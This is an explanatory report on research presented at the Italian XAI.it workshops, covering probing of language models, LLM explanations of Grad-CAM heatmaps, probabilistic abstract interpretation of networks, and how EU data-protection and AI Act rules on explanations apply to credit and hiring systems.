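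The results for humour and for mixed errors are harder to interpret. The jokes came from a humour collection, while the other sentences came from news headlines or Wikipedia. A probe could therefore separate them by style without detecting humour, which might explain why even the lowest layers scored well. A fairer test would compare each joke with a version of it without the punchline.

On mixed errors, no model reached a compression of 2, and Gjinika and colleagues concluded that the models have a limited ability to recognise incorrect sentences in general. But each probe received only an average of the representations of all the words in a sentence, and averaging could easily obscure a missing "s". Researchers could test the model itself by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "that teacher tours" than to "that teacher tour".

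All the sentences were in English. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reviews 160 studies on linguistic information inside such models. It identifies a focus on English as a limitation of some earlier work and includes research on other languages.

### Putting heatmaps into words

The other paper on language models was aimed at people without the technical knowledge that probing requires. In *Using LLMs to explain AI-generated art classification via Grad-CAM heatmaps*, Castellano, Miccoli and colleagues began with a classifier that distinguishes human art from AI-generated art with 97% accuracy. They used Grad-CAM to colour the regions of each image that most influenced the classifier's decision. They then gave the coloured image to a language model that can process images and asked it to explain why the classifier had focused on those regions.

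They compared three such models on 50 human and 50 AI-generated works. One score measured how well the text matched the coloured picture, and another how well it matched the correct label. They also read the explanations for four of the pictures.

| Model | Match with picture | Match with label | The researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVa-NeXt | 0.22 | 0.14 | Most insightful, but weaker on human art |
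| InstructBLIP | 0.26 | 0.14 | Often mistook the heatmap for a thermal image |
| KOSMOS-2 | 0.26 | 0.14 | Found relevant regions, but was vague |

InstructBLIP's mistake shows the limits of the scores. Its texts attributed the warm colours to infrared radiation and, for a picture of buildings, mentioned fires. Yet it had a better total score than LLaVa-NeXt, whose explanations the researchers preferred. The first score rewards any text that fits the coloured picture, and a heatmap looks like a thermal image. The second score was the same for all three models.

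A description is faithful to the classifier only if it matches the heatmap and the heatmap matches what the classifier does. A description can sound sensible without matching the heatmap. For a landscape, KOSMOS-2 generated a description suggesting that the classifier had focused on yellow and orange spots because people associate those colours with happiness. The colours may have come from the heatmap rather than the painting. A simple check would be to put a different heatmap on the same picture and see whether the description changes.

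Even a perfect description of the heatmap would show only where the important regions are. LLaVa-NeXt's explanation for one AI-generated portrait mentioned the face and hair colour, but the classifier might have relied on skin texture or tiny traces left by the image generator. The language model had no access to the classifier's internal workings, so its reasons were guesses. The researchers could test the guess about hair by changing the hair colour in the image and running the classifier again.

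One of the published explanations also seems to name the wrong class. Castellano and colleagues state that the classifier was right about all four pictures and that people made the last two. If the texts are in the same order as the pictures, LLaVa-NeXt's last text explains an "AI Generated" label that the classifier never gave to that picture. A user who saw only this fluent text would be misinformed about the classifier's decision.

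The study did not test whether the texts help users. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally. Participants identified dog breeds using either Grad-CAM alone or Grad-CAM with a text by GPT-4o, and the researchers examined the effects on understanding, confidence and accuracy.

Members of the Bari group have since looked more closely at the models. In *Unveiling Visual Features in Artwork Classification*, Scaringi, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) combine text with activation maximisation, which creates images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network. This connects the text more directly to what the classifier has learned. In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, Fanelli, De Marinis and colleagues (2026) study the models that write the descriptions, and note that the visual reasoning behind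 the models' fluent texts is still opaque.

### Analysing all possible inputs

In Bolzano, Zhuofan Zhang and Herbert Wiklicky of Imperial College London presented a method for studying how a network handles all its possible inputs. Most of the workshop's methods explain one output at a time. They posted their paper, *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, online in 2026.

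Abstract interpretation is a way to analyse a program without running it on every input. It sorts the inputs into groups and calculates what happens to each group. The classical version covers the worst case and can guarantee that no input in a group causes a certain error. The probabilistic version estimates how likely each outcome is. Its central formula is

f# = A′ · f · G

From right to left, G spreads each group's probability evenly over its members, f applies a layer of the network, and A′ sorts the results into groups again.

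In the paper's simplest example, a layer adds two whole numbers from −3 to 3 and replaces any negative sum with zero. The groups are negative, zero and positive. If the numbers are equally likely, each input is negative with probability 3/7, zero with probability 1/7 and positive with probability 3/7. The method correctly calculates that the output is zero with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7.

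The even spread is also a weakness. Suppose the only negative input that ever occurs is −3 and the only positive one is 1. Their sum is always negative, but the method would still assign a probability of one third to a positive sum, because it assumes that all members of a group are equally common. Smaller groups reduce the error but require more computation.

For a realistic test, Zhang and Wiklicky used a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. They divided each image into 16 blocks and made every block entirely dark or bright, which left 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible images. They found, for example, that a bright top-left corner made the network more likely to answer "3". But 16 dark or bright blocks barely resemble handwriting, so the network may treat real digits differently. The paper gives no measure of how well the simplified images predict the network's behaviour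 on real ones.

In the position paper, Polignano and colleagues write that this work's experiments included adversarial attacks, small changes to an input designed to cause errors, and that the method made the network more robust against them. The version posted in 2026 contains no such experiment. It mentions an attack only to describe what an earlier tool can do, and states that the new method has a different purpose.

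Zhang and Wiklicky acknowledged that most of their examples had few dimensions, while real networks have many. Their next paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026), offers two other ways to simplify the inputs. One fits a smooth curve to their probabilities, and the other represents each cluster of similar inputs by its centre. Both could follow the data more closely than a fixed grid, but the examples are still small, such as 13 data points and a layer that computes 2x + 1.

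### The series in 2025 and 2026

No edition of XAI.it after Bolzano is known. AIxIA counts its 2024 conference as the 23rd and the one in Perugia on 6–9 October 2026 as the 24th (*24th International Conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In 2025, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) took place in Bologna. Its list of 56 workshops included one on healthcare with AIxIA in its name, but not XAI.it (ECAI, 2025). Seven had explainable AI in their titles, and Castellano and two co-authors of the heatmap paper helped to organise one of these, on medicine.

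For Perugia, AIxIA's *Call for Workshop Proposals* (2026) set a minimum of five expected submissions for a half-day workshop and eight for a full day. The conference organisers could cancel workshops that fell short or merge them with other events, and could also combine workshops on similar topics. Established workshops could send a short message with their expected length and number of submissions instead of a full proposal. XAI.it received eight submissions in 2024, which would have met either minimum.

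It is not known whether its organisers applied. In June 2026, the workshop's home page, *Workshop Details*, announced no new edition. The AIxIA mailing list carried calls for four other Perugia workshops between 9 and 16 June, but none for XAI.it. A call could have gone out at another time, and proceedings sometimes appear months after a meeting, so the series may not have ended.

The plans for Perugia did include related topics. AIxIA listed transparency, fairness and accountability among the ethical and cultural issues on the conference's home page. BEWARE, a workshop on the ethics of AI, was planning its fourth edition. Its announcement invited work on bias, risk, explainability and the role of logic from philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists (BEWARE, 2026). The organisers see logical rules as a promising basis for ethical decisions by machines because the rules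 are easy to understand and well suited to representing causes.

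## How the workshop's research relates to EU rules, 2018 to 2026

From the first call in 2020 to the last preface in 2024, the organisers of XAI.it cited EU law as a reason for their research. In 2022, Musto and colleagues wrote that the GDPR "emphasized the users' right to explanation". The call for the 2023 edition, reproduced in APICe's *XAI.it 2023* (2023), made the same claim about the AI Act, then still a draft. A year later, Polignano and colleagues mentioned only the GDPR, although the AI Act had become law and contained an explicit right to explanation. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR also contains one, and the EU's highest court did not rule on the question until 2025.

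### The right to explanation in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation.

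Articles 13 to 15 require organisations that make such decisions to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decisions' significance and likely consequences for that person. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. A right to an explanation of the decision itself appears only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory statements that help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves.

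In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions. The European Parliament had proposed putting one in the article on automated decisions, but the final text left it out. Organisations must also give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they make any decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so the three interpreted it the same way. On this view, someone refused a loan could find out that the bank's model considers income and debts, but not what had counted against them.

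Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and sufficient for that person to use other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because anyone who knows exactly how a model works can apply it to a particular case. That argument is convincing for a short list of rules, but with a deep neural network, someone could reproduce the decision this way without understanding it.

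The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Article 15 in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court decided that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

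The court suggested that a company could tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed in 2017 and which participants judged at the workshop in Udine. A counterfactual has a legal advantage because the company can run the changed case through its model and confirm that the result changes. An attribution from LIME is riskier because its ranking of features can be wrong, as the Udine benchmark showed. But a single counterfactual leaves out other factors, so it might not be enough to explain the procedure.

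The ruling applies to automated decisions within the scope of Article 22. The court had decided in 2023 that these can include a credit score itself, if a lender relies heavily on it.

### Who owes an explanation under the AI Act

In 2019, before the AI Act, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One is transparency, which includes keeping records of how a system was built, telling people that they are dealing with AI, and being able to explain the system's decisions. People whose lives are significantly affected by a system should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their expertise. The group accepted that making a system more explainable might sometimes make it less accurate, the conflict that motivated the workshop's founding.

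The AI Act set binding rules for high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. If a bank buys a credit model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Status in December 2026 |
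|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | The organisation responsible for the data | The person concerned | Meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the data | The person concerned | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Applies, with exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit |
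| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the case | People who use the system or see its output | Notice that AI is involved, and labels on some content | Applies |

The instructions required by Article 13 of the AI Act must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. An applicant has no right to these instructions but can ask the bank for an explanation under Article 86. The bank depends on the software company for much of the information it can give.

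Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only those based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). After the 2025 ruling, it will probably matter most when a loan officer or recruiter makes the final decision. The GDPR continues to apply alongside it (Article 2(7), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

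Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It is less clear when Article 86 began to apply. The postponement concerns Chapter III of the AI Act, and Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94) — Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance* places Article 86 in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that other duties for high-risk systems were not deferred. If the postponement does not cover Article 86, people have had the right to an explanation under it since August 2026.

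This is doubtful for two reasons. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and the amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, the exemption would mean that Article 86 does not apply to banks and employers using today's systems, and an unchanged system could remain exempt after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

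Article 50's duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). For example, chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and deepfakes need a label. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that older systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Article 50 does not require reasons for a system's outputs. If a bank used a chatbot to explain why it refused credit, the chatbot would have to disclose that it was AI, but Article 50 would not require its explanation to match how the credit model reached the decision.

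Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 states that it adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. But it does require some people to disclose their use of AI. Patients have a right to know when doctors use it, lawyers and other professionals must tell their clients, and employers must tell their workers. For employers, the law refers to a 1997 decree, extended in 2022, that requires them to disclose the logic and main parameters of fully automated systems, including those used for hiring. Public bodies must make it possible to learn how their AI works and to trace its use, and a person remains responsible for the decision.

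### Fed-XAI: shared rules without shared data

Several banks could build a better credit model if they combined their records, but data protection law or competition may stop them from sharing. In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which averages them. Researchers usually do this with neural networks, so the result is a black box. *Fed-XAI*, a survey by Corcuera Bárcena, Daole and colleagues presented in Udine in 2022, describes how to use interpretable models instead.

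Their own method uses rules such as this one:

IF income is low AND repayments are high, THEN score = γ₀ + γ₁ × income + γ₂ × repayments

The words "low" and "high" stand for fuzzy sets, which means that a value can belong to more than one of them to different degrees. An income of 800 euros might be low to degree 0.7 and medium to degree 0.3. If repayments of 300 euros are high to degree 0.6, the rule above applies with a strength of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For a group of banks, the method would work like this:

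1. The banks use the same fuzzy sets for each feature, with no more than five per feature.
2. Each bank learns rules from its own customers' records and sends the rules to the server.
3. The server puts all the rules in one list. Where rules with the same or overlapping conditions have different formulas, it takes a weighted average of their coefficients. Rules that cover more cases and hold more reliably count for more.
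4. The server sends the combined list back to the banks.
5. To score an applicant, a bank uses only the rule that applies most strongly.

Suppose two banks score applicants with low incomes and high repayments. One bank's formula is 0.10 + 0.20 × income, with income in thousands of euros, and the other's is 0.20 + 0.10 × income. If the first formula has three times the weight of the second, the combined formula is 0.125 + 0.175 × income. An applicant with an income of 800 euros scores 0.265, between the separate scores of 0.26 and 0.28.

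Earlier methods averaged the results of every rule that applied to some degree, which makes an individual score harder to follow. Renda (2022) reports in *An Approach to Federated Learning of Explainable Fuzzy Regression Models* that, on benchmark data, the shared rules predicted more accurately than rules learned from one participant's data alone and about as accurately as rules learned from pooled data.

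A bank using this method could show a customer the exact rule that produced the score. Because the rule is part of the model, it is certain to reflect how the model works. A software company would also find it easier to meet Article 13, and the banks could show that they had not exchanged customer records.

However, the rule ends in a formula, and after the 2025 ruling the bank would have to put it into words, perhaps by saying what income would have been enough. Even that could be complicated, because a small change in income can make a different rule the strongest and cause the score to jump. The bank may also be unable to justify a coefficient if the evidence for it is in another bank's records.

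A rule based on one unusual customer could reveal private information about that person, and Corcuera Bárcena and colleagues list data leakage as an open problem. The GDPR still applies to the records each bank uses for training.

### Bias in recruitment

An employer could explain every rejection and still discriminate. *A Comprehensive Strategy to Bias and Mitigation in Human Resource Decision Systems*, by D'Amicantonio, Kizhakkam Kulangara and colleagues, compares ways to reduce bias. It gives an example from US guidelines in which an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). Unlike the AI Act, the guidelines set a threshold, treating a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. In this example the threshold is 48%, and the rate for Black applicants falls below it.

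For their experiment, the group used about 40,000 records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They trained three graph neural networks, which connect each record to the most similar ones, and applied four corrections for gender bias:

- **Reweighing** changes how much each training record counts.
- **Prejudice remover** penalises the model during training if its predictions depend on gender.
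- **Rich subgroup fairness** tries to equalise errors across smaller groups as well as between men and women.
- **Reject option classification** changes uncertain predictions after training.

The table gives results for one network, GAT. The selection gap is the difference between men and women in the share of favourable predictions, and the opportunity gap is the same difference among people who actually earned more than 50,000 dollars. The last column compares the ratio of wrongly favourable to wrongly unfavourable predictions. Smaller gaps are better.

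| Correction | Accuracy | Selection gap | Opportunity gap | Accuracy gap | Error-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8293 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0067 | 0.0064 |
| Reweighing | 0.7020 | 0.0044 | 0.0081 | 0.0055 | 0.0259 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.8285 | 0.0066 | 0.0052 | 0.0023 | 0.0146 |
| Rich subgroup fairness | 0.8277 | 0.0050 | 0.0062 | 0.0011 | 0.0096 |
| Reject option | 0.8833 | 0.0011 | 0.0071 | 0.0098 | 0.0044 |

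D'Amicantonio and colleagues considered GAT with reject option classification the best combination, but it made two of the four gaps wider than they were without correction. They rightly concluded that none of the corrections was best on every measure.

Some of the figures need checking. In this census data, about 30% of men and 11% of women earned more than 50,000 dollars, so an uncorrected model would normally show a large selection gap between men and women. Here the gap was at most one percentage point for all three networks. Reject option classification also raised the accuracy of all three by four to five points, which is surprising because corrections for bias usually reduce accuracy or leave it about the same.

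From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. A comparison like this, using real job applications, could help a provider show that it had done so. The group used census incomes, which do not measure how well someone would do a job, and tested only for gender bias. An employer would need sensitive data to test for ethnic bias. The 2026 amendment allows deployers as well as providers to process such data for this purpose, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

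A rejected candidate would learn nothing from these averages about their own case. A graph network's predictions are harder to explain because they also depend on similar people's records, which the employer may have to keep confidential. Reject option classification raises another legal problem because it uses gender in the final decision, and treating men and women differently at that point could itself be discrimination. The group left transparency for future work.

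### Paying developers to explain

In a 2024 paper, Daehyun Yoo and Caterina Giannetti looked at why developers would build fair and explainable systems. According to Polignano and colleagues, the paper treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which users (the principals) depend on the work of developers (the agents), whose interests differ from theirs. Yoo and Giannetti found that contracts with performance-based pay led to greater compliance with ethical standards, and that the effect depended on how much developers dislike risk.

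For example, a bank might offer a developer a bonus of 10,000 euros if an auditor finds that the system's explanations match the model. Suppose careful work costs the developer 2,000 euros and raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%. The work then raises the expected bonus by 3,000 euros, which is more than it costs. A developer who strongly dislikes risk might still refuse to do it, because they would spend the 2,000 euros even if the system failed the audit.

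The AI Act also relies on contracts. Under Article 25, a provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendment introduced fines for breaches, although the duty starts only in December 2027. Incentives like those Yoo and Giannetti propose could make suppliers more willing to cooperate, and a signed contract would help a bank show that it had assigned responsibility for explanations.

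The contract would not transfer the bank's legal duties to the developer, and the refused applicant is not a party to it. The result also depends on what the auditor measures, since a bonus paid only for fidelity could reward an explanation that ranks the features wrongly.

### Funding and institutional links

EU money supported some of this research. Polignano and colleagues report that FAIR (Future AI Research), an Italian project financed by the EU's pandemic recovery fund, NextGenerationEU, partly funded the 2024 edition. FAIR also funded D'Amicantonio and colleagues. Hexa-X, an EU research project on 6G mobile networks, and the Italian research ministry supported Fed-XAI. The EU's Innovation Radar, which identifies promising results from EU-funded projects, named Fed-XAI a key innovation.

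The 2023 edition opened with a presentation of SoBigData.it, another project in Italy's recovery plan, according to the *Workshop Program*. Giovanni Stilo, that year's invited speaker, coordinated the project's work on responsible data science and training.

Erasmo Purificato's job at the Joint Research Centre, which provides the Commission with scientific advice, is the closest link to EU policymaking. But he did his work for the 2024 edition while still at Magdeburg. According to a note in the preface, the views are his own and "may not, under any circumstances, be regarded as an official position" of the Commission.

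None of these links shows that the workshop influenced the law. The GDPR and the 2019 guidelines are older than the workshop, and its organisers and authors cited them to justify their research. The AI Act refers to other laws and to the guidelines, not to research papers. Words such as "transparency" and "trustworthy" appear in both the legislation and the workshop's papers, but they were common in the field before either. Technical standards or the Commission's guidance on high-risk systems would be more likely to cite XAI.it, but whether they do is an open question.
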